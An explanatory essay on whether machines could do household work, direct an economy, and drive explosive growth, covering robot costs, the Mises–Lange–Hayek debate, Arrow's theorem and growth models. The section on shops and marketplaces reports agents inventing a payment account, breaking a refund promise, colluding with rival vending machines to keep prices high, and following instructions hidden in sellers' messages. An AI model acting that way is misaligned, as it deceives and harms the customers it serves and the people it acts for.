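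For most household work, robots' ability is a bigger obstacle than their price, because humanoids are already fairly cheap. Stanford HAI lists Unitree's R1 from $4,900 and its G1 from $13,500. 1X opened a waiting list for NEO at about $20,000 or $499 a month, with deliveries in the United States planned for 2026. The monthly price is about $16 a day, much less than a nanny's wages. Figure's humanoid is more expensive, at $130,000 according to Rivière and Denain.

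Production of humanoid robots is growing, but few of them do regular work in homes. By early 2026 AgiBot had made about 10,000 humanoids, which it uses or sells for data collection and industry. Figure's earlier model spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Stanford HAI notes that most companies still announce plans and intended uses instead of publishing verified results. It also doubts there will be enough buyers for all the humanoids companies want to build.

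ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, dates from 2014, well before the current humanoids. An emergency stop usually makes a machine safe by cutting its power, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on the child it was looking after. Careful handling is another problem. Seven of the nine models that Artificial Analysis tested in simulation broke a dish at least once, even though they had been told it was fragile.

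### Will robots improve quickly?

Robots have done several everyday tasks much sooner than experts expected. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "Humanoid Olympic Games" of tasks such as opening doors and hanging up a shirt. Scientific American reports that he expected them to take years, but a robot completed some within months. The company Physical Intelligence used less than nine hours of training data for most of its attempts, though its average success rate was only about 52%.

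Robots also show signs of starting to transfer skills. Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7 folded t-shirts with an 80% success rate on an industrial robot for which it had no folding data. Experienced human operators did about as well when they first used that robot for the task. Another company, Generalist, claims 99% reliability for its GEN-1 model on a range of physical tasks, according to Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026). If more data and computing power keep improving robot models, as they did language models, progress could be very fast. Robots would also collect more data as they work.

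Better control software can improve a robot's performance even without a better model. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. After researchers let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded every time in about four minutes. The computing cost fell from $164 to $13 per attempt, which is still expensive for such a simple task.

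Sceptics doubt that the demonstrations show general ability. Physical Intelligence said its robot combined skills in a new way when it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, but The Decoder found that the training data included a robot opening an air fryer and putting a bottle inside. The robot also failed at the task until a person coached it through the steps. Small changes in a robot's surroundings can also greatly affect its performance. In the PhAIL tests, swapping the sides of a camera and a bin changed one model's completion rate by 22 percentage points. Fauna Robotics' walking robot handled almost every floor but tripped on an unusually rough carpet.

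Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch, and that humanoids will not learn dexterity from videos because videos don't record what a person's hands feel. If he is right, this would be a serious problem for world-action models in particular. It might also help explain why language models can direct a robot across a room but have such trouble getting it to pick up a dish.

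PhAIL's results suggest that touch is not the only problem. The people controlling the arm could not feel the objects with their own fingers, yet they were about seven times as fast as the best model. Better software could therefore make existing hardware much better at moving spoons and towels. Brooks's objection is stronger for work such as washing a wriggling baby, where a carer has to feel how firmly to hold on.

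## What it would take to direct an economy

Directing an economy means deciding what to make, who makes it and who receives it. This requires none of the dexterity that household robots lack, and a single program could make all these decisions in a country where people still did all the work. Directing an economy is different from doing the jobs within it, so good results on freelance projects and office tasks are weak evidence that a machine could direct one.

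Directing an economy requires computing a plan, gathering the knowledge the plan needs, and choosing the objective used to compare plans. Computers have become very good at computing plans. Economists have argued for a century about whether a central authority could gather the knowledge. Faster computers don't help choose the objective.

### A plan for bread and cloth

Suppose an economy makes only two things, from two resources:

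| | Labour hours | Machine hours | Value of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cloth | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Hours available | 100 | 80 | |

If *b* is the amount of bread and *c* the amount of cloth, the planner wants to make 4b + 5c as large as possible without running out of either resource:

b + 2c ≤ 100 (labour)

2b + c ≤ 80 (machines)

Mathematicians call this a linear programme. The possible plans form a region with straight edges, and at least one of the best plans always lies at a corner, so the planner only has to compare the four corners. The last two columns give each plan's value under two sets of values for bread and cloth.

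| Plan | Labour used | Machine time used | Bread 4, cloth 5 | Bread 9, cloth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 cloth | 100 | 50 | 250 | 200 |
| 40 bread | 40 | 80 | 160 | 360 |
| 20 bread and 40 cloth | 100 | 80 | 280 | 340 |

With the original values, the best plan is 20 bread and 40 cloth, worth 280. The calculation also gives each resource a shadow price, which is the value of one more hour of it. With 101 hours of labour, the best plan would be worth 282, so the shadow price of labour is 2. An extra machine hour instead would raise the total to 281, so the shadow price of machine time is 1.

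Shadow prices let people make local decisions without redoing the whole plan. Suppose someone proposes making soap, which takes one hour of labour and one of machine time. Those hours are worth 2 + 1 = 3 in their present use, so soap is worth making only if its value is above 3. People can work this out without knowing anything about bread or cloth.

If bread is worth 9 and cloth 4, the best plan is 40 bread and no cloth. Sixty hours of labour go unused, so the shadow price of labour falls to zero, while that of machine time rises to 4.5. The workers, machines and recipes are the same as before. In this economy, the mixed plan stays the best as long as a unit of bread is worth between half and twice as much as a unit of cloth. People who disagree within that range would choose the same plan, but a slight change in the values that crosses the upper limit can end cloth production. The solver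 can find these limits, but the planner has to supply the values.

Linear programming uses the same method for a few products as for the millions in a real economy. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) recounts how the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that planners could treat production as a linear programming problem, with shadow prices for accounting. Hungarian planners later used linear programming and an electronic computer to prepare a five-year investment plan for the cotton industry.

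### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The debate about whether such planning could replace markets is older than computers. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024) date its beginning to *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, an essay by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920). The essay considers a society in which the community owns all the factories, machines and raw materials. Mises accepted that people there could receive coupons for consumer goods and trade them. A beer drinker could trade his lemonade for a teetotaller's beer, and such trades would produce prices for both drinks. But nobody could buy or sell a blast furnace, so blast furnaces would have no price.

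Mises thought planners could not direct production sensibly without a common unit of value. His example was a new railway, which would make transport cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machines. Without such a unit, the planners could not tell whether the saving justified using those resources. They could still decide to build the railway, but they would be "groping in the dark". He made an exception for an economy in which nothing ever changed, since it could keep copying the last arrangement a market had produced, but he regarded such an economy as purely theoretical.

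The bread and cloth economy seems to refute him, because its planner finds a price for machine time even though nobody owns or sells the machines. Economists had made essentially this argument before him. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) summarises the usual history, in which Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had shown that the best allocation under socialism solves the same equations as a perfectly competitive market. On this account, the remaining difficulty was practical, because nobody in the 1930s could solve thousands of equations at once.

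The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a way round this in 1936 and 1937. His planning board would find the prices by trial and error:

1. The board announces a price for every means of production.
2. Managers treat these prices as fixed. They use the cheapest combination of inputs and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for.
3. Consumers decide what to buy and workers decide what jobs to take.
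4. The board raises the price of anything in short supply, lowers the price of anything in surplus, and starts again.

In the small economy, the board might begin by pricing an hour of labour and an hour of machine time at 1 each. Bread and cloth would then each cost 3 to make, less than they are worth, so managers would ask for more hours than exist and the board would raise both prices. If it raised them to 3 for labour and 2 for machine time, bread would cost 7 and cloth 8, and nobody would make either. Both products would break even with labour at 2 and machine time at 1.

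At those prices, however, managers break even whatever quantity they make, because costs per unit are constant here, so they can't work out from the prices alone that they should make 20 bread and 40 cloth. In larger economies, rising costs and customers' demand may determine the quantities, but Lange later acknowledged that he had simply assumed the process would arrive at the right prices. Cottrell and Cockshott, who favour planning, also point out that managers will request more steel than there is while the board is still searching for those prices. A market gives the steel to whoever pays most, but Lange's system has no such rule, and the shortages could spread from one industry to the next before the prices settled.

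*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) shifted the dispute from calculation to knowledge. Hayek wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if someone had all the relevant information. He agreed that a single mind directing a small economy would need something like shadow prices. But he objected that nobody ever has all the information, because it is scattered among different people in incomplete and often contradictory pieces.

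Hayek was concerned more with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" than with scientific knowledge. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, a manager knows that one machine is standing idle, and an estate agent's knowledge may be out of date within a week. Statistics leave out most of this because they lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. Those details may decide whether a particular delivery is any use. Hayek added that economic problems arise only because things change. For example, if a supplier fails to deliver today, a plan drawn up last year doesn't help find the immediate replacement that is needed.

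Markets cope with this, he argued, because a price summarizes what people elsewhere need to know. If a tin mine closes or someone discovers a new use for tin, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less of it or switch to substitutes. Hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. In the small economy, a price of 2 for labour does the same for the soap maker.

Historians of the debate still disagree about who won. In the older account that Cottrell and Cockshott describe, Lange answered the Austrians. In a later one, by the economist Don Lavoie and others, he solved the problem of finding the right prices when tastes and techniques stay the same, which the Austrians had never considered difficult. The later account seems fairer to the Austrians, who said plainly in their texts of 1920 and 1945 that change is the difficulty.

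### What faster computers have settled

Near the end of his life, Lange thought that computers had made his own scheme obsolete. In his 1967 essay *The Computer and the Market*, he wrote that his answer to the sceptics would now be "so what's the trouble?", because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He called the market a slow computing device from before the electronic age, and an unpleasant one, because its search for prices put real people through booms and slumps.

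Lange did not want to abolish the market, though. He wrote that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that shops in socialist countries already distributed consumer goods perfectly well. He thought computers were most useful for long-term investment, where today's prices are a poor guide because the investment will change them. Planners could compute future shadow prices for it, but only "after setting up an objective function", such as the fastest growth of national income. Setting up that function, which he mentioned in passing, is the same step as deciding that bread is worth 4.

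Actual planners fell far short of Lange's equations. Cottrell and Cockshott cite Alec Nove, a critic of Soviet planning, who argued that officials could not calculate in full detail the steel, ball bearings and other intermediate goods their targets required. Officials issued instructions for broad categories instead, supplies did not match what factories needed, and the factories made up the difference through barter and favours. A foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay repeats the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko's joke that a fully detailed and balanced plan for the following year would be ready, with the help of computers, in 30,000 years.

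This part of the problem has become far easier. The basic calculation, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, allows for the fact that industries use one another's products. If every tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel in its own production, delivering 100 tonnes to customers requires a total output *x* such that x = 0.2x + 100, which gives 125 tonnes. For a whole economy, *x* and the demand *d* become long lists and the 0.2 becomes a table, *A*, of what each industry needs from every other:

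x = Ax + d

Most entries in such a table are zero, since a bakery, for example, buys nothing from most industries. This makes large tables much quicker to solve. According to *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an obstacle. The paper still considers the knowledge problem valid, because a planner with unlimited computing power would not know what to compute. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, consider the old debate settled in favour of planning, but only under that debate's assumptions that the planner has perfect knowledge of every resource and technique, knows how society values every outcome, and can rely on everyone to follow instructions.

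A recent simulation shows how much such assumptions matter. Fernández Salguero examined a program that creates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms, and runs each under three systems. In the first, a planner receives an imprecise estimate of demand, solves Leontief's equations and gives priority to essential goods. In the second, a market, firms adjust their output over ten periods as prices respond to shortages and surpluses. The third has more arbitrage (buying goods where they are cheap to sell where they are expensive) and more hedging against risk. The program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and environmental damage, so lower scores are better.

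| System | Average loss, first ten economies | Average loss, five further economies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.1018 | 0.1100 |
| Market with more arbitrage and hedging | 0.2679 | 0.2697 |
| Market | 0.3072 | 0.3127 |

The planner also won under every set of weights tried, and a search found no shocks that would reverse the result. But Fernández Salguero concludes that the experiment does not establish that planning is better. The planner has a table of the inputs each industry needs, while the market's firms neither use that table nor have to buy their inputs according to it. In one typical economy, about 41% of sectors had no firm, so the market could hardly supply their products. The program also assumes that the planner never violates people's rights, and nobody in it can invent a new product. A fair test would make both systems discover the same facts under the same physical limits.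 So far, the result mostly confirms that a planner does well when it already has the knowledge that Hayek said it could not get.

### How much could a far more capable machine know?

Some of the objections from 1945 depended on the technology of the time. A ministry that received monthly tables by post had to group things together, but a machine that could read every order, invoice and sensor could use details such as a particular ship leaving Rotterdam half empty. Cottrell and Cockshott argued in 1993 that objections based on the limits of communication and data storage were already out of date.

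A capable machine might also overcome the related objection that central planning is too slow. Hayek concluded that decisions had to be left to the "man on the spot", because the facts would change before a central board could issue its orders. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) notes that the information for a collective decision is nearly always spread across a population, but the computing can happen in one place, in many places or in some mixture. In an election, for instance, voters hold the information and a central commission counts the votes. A machine directing an economy could instead have a copy of itself on every spot. Each copy would act on local facts and report only what the others needed, perhaps in the form of prices.

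A machine planner would have more trouble with facts that do not exist yet. People often don't know what they would give up for a new kind of phone or a shorter working week until they face the choice. Lavoie made a similar point about production, where someone has to create the relevant data by trying things out. Cottrell and Cockshott accept this but deny that only private business owners can do it. They propose an innovation budget handed out by two or more separate agencies, so that an inventor rejected by one could apply to another. A machine planner could also pay for experiments, and would probably run more of them than any ministry, but it would still need people to take part and reveal honestly how they liked the results.

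### Reasons to hide information

People often gain by misinforming a planner. In the bread and cloth economy, suppose the head of the machine shop wants an easy year and reports 60 available machine hours instead of 80. The best plan for the reported figures is about 6.7 bread and 46.7 cloth, worth 260, which is 20 less than the true figures would have allowed. The planner can't detect this loss from the calculation, even with a solver a thousand times faster, because the plan is optimal for the false data.

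A more capable machine could catch this lie by measuring the machine shop's electricity use. It would have much more trouble checking whether a nurse is really too tired for another shift, or how much a family would mind moving to a different town. In these cases, the planner has to give people a reason to tell the truth.

Economists know how to get people to report their true values in some situations. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a machine hour is worth 7 to a baker and the best rival bid is 5. The baker would win the hour for 5 by bidding either 7 or 6, so understating gains nothing, and a bid of 4 would lose it. The baker can therefore do no better than to bid the true value. Groves mechanisms extend the idea by making each person bear the cost that their report imposes on others, but they guarantee honesty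 only under special conditions. Fernández Salguero notes that the simulation's penalties made exaggeration unprofitable on average, but only for one pattern of exaggeration, and that the program did not test what happens if people conspire.

A central planner can also work with less information. Albert and Hahnel describe a procedure in which each firm alone knows its own techniques. The centre estimates what each firm can do, computes the best plan as if the estimates were accurate, and sends out new prices. The firms' responses improve the estimates with each round. This needs much less data than a complete plan, but it works only if the firms respond honestly and the centre already knows which final outcomes society prefers.

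Mises had a different worry about incentives, that managers without a stake in their enterprises would have no reason to improve them. Cottrell and Cockshott answer that reputation can motivate people well enough, and note that the critics of socialism did their best work without being promised a fortune. If machines replaced the managers, this dispute might largely disappear. Copies of one system with one objective would have no careers to protect and no reason to deceive one another, if their developers had in fact given them that objective. The people the economy serves would still have reasons to distort the truth, because they would want more for themselves.

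### Arrow's theorem and the choice of values

Even with complete and honest information, a planner would have to combine what different people want. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are choosing between a plan with more bread, one with more cloth and one with more free time:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Bread | Cloth | Free time |
| Ben | Cloth | Free time | Bread |
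| Cleo | Free time | Bread | Cloth |

Suppose three people are choosing whether an economy should favor bread, cloth or free time. Two of them prefer bread to cloth, two prefer cloth to free time, and two prefer free time to bread. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no plan has majority support over both alternatives. If the group votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result. Starting with bread against cloth leads to free time, starting with cloth against free time leads to bread, and starting with free time against bread leads to cloth. A machine that set the order could therefore get any of the three results through honest votes.

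The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a defect of majority voting. His theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group. It shows that no rule can do this for every possible set of individual rankings and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
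- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

No increase in intelligence can overcome a mathematical proof, but a planner can avoid the theorem by giving up one of its assumptions, as governments routinely do. One way is to ask people how strongly they want each option as well as how they rank them. If Ben hardly cares and Cleo cares enormously, adding up the strengths might produce a clear winner. But this requires a common scale, and someone has to decide that a 9 from Ben counts the same as a 9 from Cleo. It also gives everyone a reason to exaggerate and say 10. Perhaps a future machine could prevent this by reading strength of feeling directly from people's brains, but whether equally strong feelings deserve equal weight would still be a moral question.

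The planner might instead try to infer what people want from what they buy. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that this becomes unreliable when AI systems recommend, persuade and personalise, because such a system can become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create. In the small economy, a planner with a weight of 9 on bread could persuade everyone to want more bread, and the resulting sales would appear to confirm that weight.

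Total output is a flawed score too. Catalini and colleagues warn that pursuing such measures could lead to a "Hollow Economy", in which output rises while people benefit less and less from it. They add that using other AI systems to check the work may give false confidence, because those systems can have the same blind spots.

Ruan proposes to value economic activity by how far it expands people's lasting ability to live well, and would not allow gains in one respect to make up for falling below a critical threshold in another. Such a threshold is easy to include in a linear programme. With bread worth 9 per unit and cloth 4, requiring at least 20 units of cloth changes the best plan to 30 units of bread and 20 of cloth, and lowers the total value from 360 to 350. A computer can calculate that loss, which is useful to know before a vote, but somebody has to decide that everyone should have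 clothes and that 20 units is enough.

### One planner or a market of AI agents

Machines could also direct an economy without a central planner, if AI agents bought, sold and negotiated for people and companies. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh survey how this might affect markets and firms, and ask what institutions such markets would need to work well. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish agent economies by whether they arise on purpose or spontaneously, and by how easily their effects spread into the human economy. They think the current trend is towards a large agent economy that nobody designed, with few barriers between it and the human economy. They suggest designing parts of it, for example with auctions in which each person's agent starts with the same budget.

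A market of agents can use scattered knowledge more easily than a single planner can. An agent can learn its owner's habits and circumstances and act on them without sending everything to a ministry. If Ana's agent knows that she would gladly wait a week for her cloth, it can accept a late delivery at a lower price, and no one else needs to know why. But agents still have an incentive to mislead, because Ana's agent can get her a better deal by hiding how much she is willing to pay.

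A market has an implicit objective, even though nobody sets the value of bread. Values come from what buyers are willing and able to pay, so a rich person's wishes count for more than a poor person's. Cottrell and Cockshott ask whether luxury cars are a better use of resources than simple housing just because they are more profitable. Prices also leave out things that nobody trades. Mises himself gave the example of a waterworks that would spoil a beautiful waterfall. The accounts would include lost income from tourists but not the beauty, which people would have to weigh for themselves. Replacing human traders with AI agents would not fix either problem, though a government could change the distribution of money through taxes or equal budgets.

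A market of AI agents may also differ less from a central planner than it seems. If most agents ran on the same two or three models, they might all misjudge a supplier or overreact to a rumour in the same way. The economy would then have many traders but only a few independent judgments, and it would lose much of the advantage of spreading decisions among many traders.

### Shops, marketplaces and taxes

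The experiments so far involve much smaller jobs. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In this experiment, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. The model sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to pay into an account it had made up. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for about $15, replying that it would keep the request in mind.

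In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase with newer models, better tools, and additional shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. Much of the improvement came from making the agent follow ordinary procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. A second AI agent acting as its manager helped less, partly because it also tended to approve generous requests. Both agents favored a proposed contract to buy onions later at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that American law forbids trading in onion futures.

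Andon Labs also compares models in a simulated version, Vending-Bench. In its second edition, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers by email. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000. Newer models may well do better.

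How Opus 4.6 earned its money matters more for directing an economy. It was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and in a version with competing machines it arranged with its rivals to keep prices high. This was good management by the measure it was given, but customers would have judged the results differently, and the working definition of "better than humans" here depends on the judgement of the people affected.

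Running a shop is also easier than directing an economy because a shop can rely on market prices, while an agent that set everyone's prices would have none to consult. Mises made a similar point about the publicly owned enterprises of his time, which he argued could keep sensible accounts only because the market around them supplied prices. The shop agents could likewise look up the price of a soft drink, which already reflected what growers, bottlers and shippers knew.

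*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which 100 AI agents acting for customers looked for restaurants or tradespeople among 300 agents acting for businesses. With good search tools, the strongest models often found suitable deals. But the models strongly favoured the first acceptable offer, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. Most models also did worse when they had more options, because they compared only a few. Some believed fake credentials or followed instructions hidden in a seller's messages, and sent their customers' money to the wrong business. If buyers reward speed over quality, the harm extends beyond individual customers, because prices stop carrying the information that makes markets useful.

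In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce tested machine learning on a task closer to government, setting income tax rates in small simulated societies. The members of these societies collected wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. They differed in skill and used reinforcement learning to learn how hard to work. A second learning system, the planner, set the tax rates and shared the revenue equally among the members. Both the members and the planner kept adapting, and some members learned to alternate between high and low incomes to pay less tax. The researchers had earlier reported that the planner's taxes achieved a 16% better balance of equality and productivity than those set by a leading formula from economics.

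The experiment is an encouraging sign that machines can compute economic policy, since the planner did well even against simulated people who were trying to outwit it. But the planner could run its society millions of times, which no finance ministry can do. The researchers also chose what "better balance" meant, defining it as equality multiplied by productivity. On that measure, a society with an equality score of 0.8 and an output of 700 gets 560 and beats one with a score of 0.5 and an output of 1,000, which gets 500. A voter who cares mainly about total output would prefer the second society, and the planner's results can't show that she is wrong.

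## Growth and wages if machines did all the work

A voter who cares mainly about total output might want machines to do an economy's work as well as direct it, because output could then grow far faster than it ever has. But people could end up earning almost none of that output by working.

### Machines that build machines

A bakery that buys a second oven gets more bread only if somebody can run it. With a fixed number of workers, each additional machine adds less output than the one before, until buying more is no longer worthwhile. This limit disappears if machines can run the ovens, build new ones and mine the metal for them. Doubling the number of machines would then double output, as long as there was enough land, energy and raw material.

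Growth would follow a simple rule:

g = sA − d

Here *g* is the yearly growth rate, *s* is the share of output that goes into new machines, *A* is yearly output per unit of capital (machines, buildings and so on), and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose an economy has capital worth 300 and produces 100 a year, so *A* = 1/3. If it reinvests half its output, it adds 50 in new capital. With *d* = 0.05, it loses 15 to wear, so its capital grows by 35, or 11.7%, and its output grows at the same rate.

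The doubling time is about 0.69 divided by *g*, or roughly 6 years. If capital produced its full value every year (A = 1), the economy would grow at a rate of 45% and double in about 1.5 years. Saving more would help less, since the first economy would need about 2.4 years to double even if it reinvested everything and its people consumed nothing. Forecasts of very fast growth therefore depend mostly on how quickly machines can produce their own value.

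### Shulman's case for doubling in months

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, made the best-known case for very fast economic growth in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* (2024). He thinks the world economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, could eventually double every few months or faster. He assumes that machines can do everything the most productive people can, on no more power than a human brain uses, about 20 watts. He considers it more likely than not that this transition will clearly begin within 20 years.

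His main estimates concern how soon each part of a machine economy could pay for a copy of itself:

- **Chips.** An H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost about $30,000, and Shulman thinks its computing power is close to a brain's. If it did the work of a professional who earns $100 an hour, it would earn its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks.
- **Robots.** An industrial robot costs $50,000 to $100,000. With good enough software and better hardware, he thinks, it could replace several factory workers and pay for itself in well under a year.
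- **Energy.** In very sunny places, the best solar panels generate the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. The price of panels has fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1. Shulman expects roughly another tenfold improvement, which could let the energy supply double every month.

Living things show that fast copying is physically possible. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days.

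Growth on Earth would stop when machines ran out of resources or produced more waste heat than the planet could release. Humanity uses about 10¹³ watts, and about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5–10% of that would give each person about a million watts, enough to run 50,000 machines that each match a human brain. Energy use would then be about a thousand times today's level, or ten doublings. That would take 15 years at one doubling every 1.5 years, or ten months at one a month.

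These estimates are probably too optimistic about speed. The two-week payback for a chip values its work at today's wages, but those wages would fall as the chips multiplied. Shulman himself expects the price of a lawyer's time to fall sharply compared with the price of toast. He also acknowledges that payback takes longer when production expands quickly, because manufacturers have to build the factories first. In 2022 TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer, had about $100 billion of plant and equipment and only about $70 billion of revenue.

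Under the growth rule, an economy that reinvests half its output would need an *A* of about 17 to double every month. All of its capital, including its mines, ports and power lines, would have to produce 17 times its own value every year. Doubling once a year would require an *A* of only about 1.5, which seems much more plausible.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, asked why computers had not already sped up growth. Shulman answered that they could do only a small part of the economy's work, so the work they could not do soon limited the gains from more computing. Wiblin also pointed out that complicated organisms reproduce more slowly than simple ones. Shulman agreed, but blamed this largely on scarce food and slow learning. Breeders have produced chickens that grow enormous in six weeks when they have plenty to eat, and a trained AI model can be copied without repeating its training.

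Another objection is that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns. For example, a trillionfold larger economy might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so. Shulman replied that his argument doesn't depend on machines being much cleverer than people, because huge numbers of machines at the level of the best human workers would be enough.

Governments might also forbid so much building, as many have restricted nuclear power. Shulman thinks a few permissive countries could become so rich, or so powerful militarily, that others would follow. He accepts that the great powers might agree to go more slowly, perhaps doubling the economy every year instead of every month. Some processes, such as growing a crystal or cooling metal, also take a fixed time. He had not found one that would prevent fast growth, but nobody has tried to run an economy at that speed.

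### If people still had to do 5% of the work

Shulman's case is much weaker if machines can do nearly all of the work but not all of it. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work, and people must do 5 of those hours. Even if machines did the other 95 hours' work instantly and for free, the same people could make at most 100 / 5 = 20 times as many products. If machines made those 95 hours' work only ten times as productive, each product would take 5 + 9.5 = 14.5 hours, and output per worker would rise about sevenfold.

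All output depends on the 5% of work that people still do, and machines cannot yet speed that work up. This bottleneck limits the rise in output per worker to 20-fold, but does not limit how quickly that level is reached. A 20-fold rise is a little over four doublings, which would take about 26 years if output per worker doubled every six years. After that, growth would depend on people getting better at the remaining tasks.

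The limit also holds only if nothing can replace the human work. If the law requires a human engineer to inspect every bridge, faster construction soon leads to a queue for inspections. The limit would be higher if builders could switch to bridges that need less inspection.

Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, is a milder version of this problem. Suppose a worker can make one shirt or give one haircut in an hour, and people always want equal numbers of each. A shirt and a haircut together take two hours of work. If shirt-making becomes ten times as productive, the pair takes 1.1 hours and people get 82% more of both. Another tenfold improvement cuts the time to 1.01 hours, for a further gain of only 9%. Nearly all work is now haircutting. Haircuts have also become much more expensive compared with shirts, because barbers' pay must keep up with what they could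 earn elsewhere.

Shulman replies that farming once made up most of the economy and shrank in the same way, yet people are now vastly richer. He adds that economists often name management or marketing as the bottleneck, although the machines he assumes could do those jobs as well as people can. This is a good answer to economists who have not accepted his assumption, but it doesn't show that such machines will exist, and the models that met 65% of Epoch's requirements for office work still left plenty for people to do.

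Baumol's effect could persist even after machines do everything. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford, told Epoch AI that people tend to spend little on a new product while it is rare, more as it gets cheaper, and less again once they have enough of it. Statisticians measure growth as an average across goods, weighted by spending on each. If most spending is always on goods that are still fairly hard to make, measured growth could stay modest for a while even as the world changed dramatically.

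### What growth models predict

Economists' forecasts depend heavily on which growth model they use. In Charles Jones's model, technology improves faster when more people do research, although ideas get harder to find. Replacing scarce human researchers with billions of machines then makes growth extremely fast. Trammell objects that the model puts no limit on how much research can happen at once. Engineers can speed up an assembly line, but no number of them could improve it without limit in five minutes. He adds that the model could also underestimate growth, because one large AI system might avoid the delays people face when they divide up a project.

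In Schumpeterian models, innovators need a temporary monopoly to recover their costs. If a rival releases a better product immediately, few companies will pay for research, however cheap the researchers are. Trammell sees some of this in the market for language models, where customers quickly switch to whichever company leads.

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, reaches an intermediate result. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computing can do all production and research. If computing grows at a rate of *g*, output grows at

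g × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell cites a well-known estimate that, over the last century, research effort had to grow about three times as fast as productivity, which corresponds to a β of 3. If computing grew by 30% a year, output would then grow by 40%. This is extremely fast, but it doesn't keep accelerating.

Restrepo's model produces steady growth because it treats the growth of computing as given. In the economy Shulman describes, extra output pays for more chips, which produce more output and better technology. Adding that feedback to Restrepo's equations would make growth accelerate until something else ran out. Restrepo and Shulman therefore disagree mainly about how fast people and machines could expand the supply of computing.

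An economy growing 30% a year would become about 700 times larger in 25 years. Shulman says the vast majority of economists think such growth is extremely unlikely. He finds this odd, because their standard models tend to predict it once machines can replace workers. Trammell thinks growth will more likely than not reach about ten times its present rate within fifty years.

### Why trade with machines may not pay a living wage

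People might still find paid work even if machines were better than them at everything. Suppose a machine can make 100 loaves or 20 shirts in an hour, and a person can make 5 loaves or 4 shirts. In the time it takes to make one shirt, the machine could bake 5 loaves, but the person could bake only 1.25. If the person makes shirts and trades them for 4 loaves each, an hour's work brings in 16 loaves instead of 5. The machine's owner gains too, because using the machine to make a shirt would mean baking 5 fewer loaves.

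People can gain from trading with machines that are better than them at everything, as long as the machines are not better by the same proportion at every task. This is the principle of comparative advantage. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* uses it to argue that wages would rise after full automation, at least in the simplest models. Similarly, Italians earn more by trading with the rest of the world than they would if they were the only people in it.

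The principle of comparative advantage shows that trade is worthwhile, but not that it pays enough to live on. Suppose a person makes as many shirts in an hour as a machine makes in 12 minutes. Nobody will pay more for that hour than 12 minutes of machine time costs. If a machine costs $100 an hour to run, the person can earn at most $20 an hour. If competition brings the machine's cost down to $1 an hour, that limit falls to 20 cents.

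A wage of 20 cents an hour could still buy a lot if machines made everything else equally cheap. The machine time in a loaf of bread, for example, would cost only 1 cent. But growing the wheat takes land. If the owners of machines want the same land for solar panels and data centres, they may bid up its price until the wheat in a loaf costs 50 cents. An hour's work would then buy less than half a loaf.

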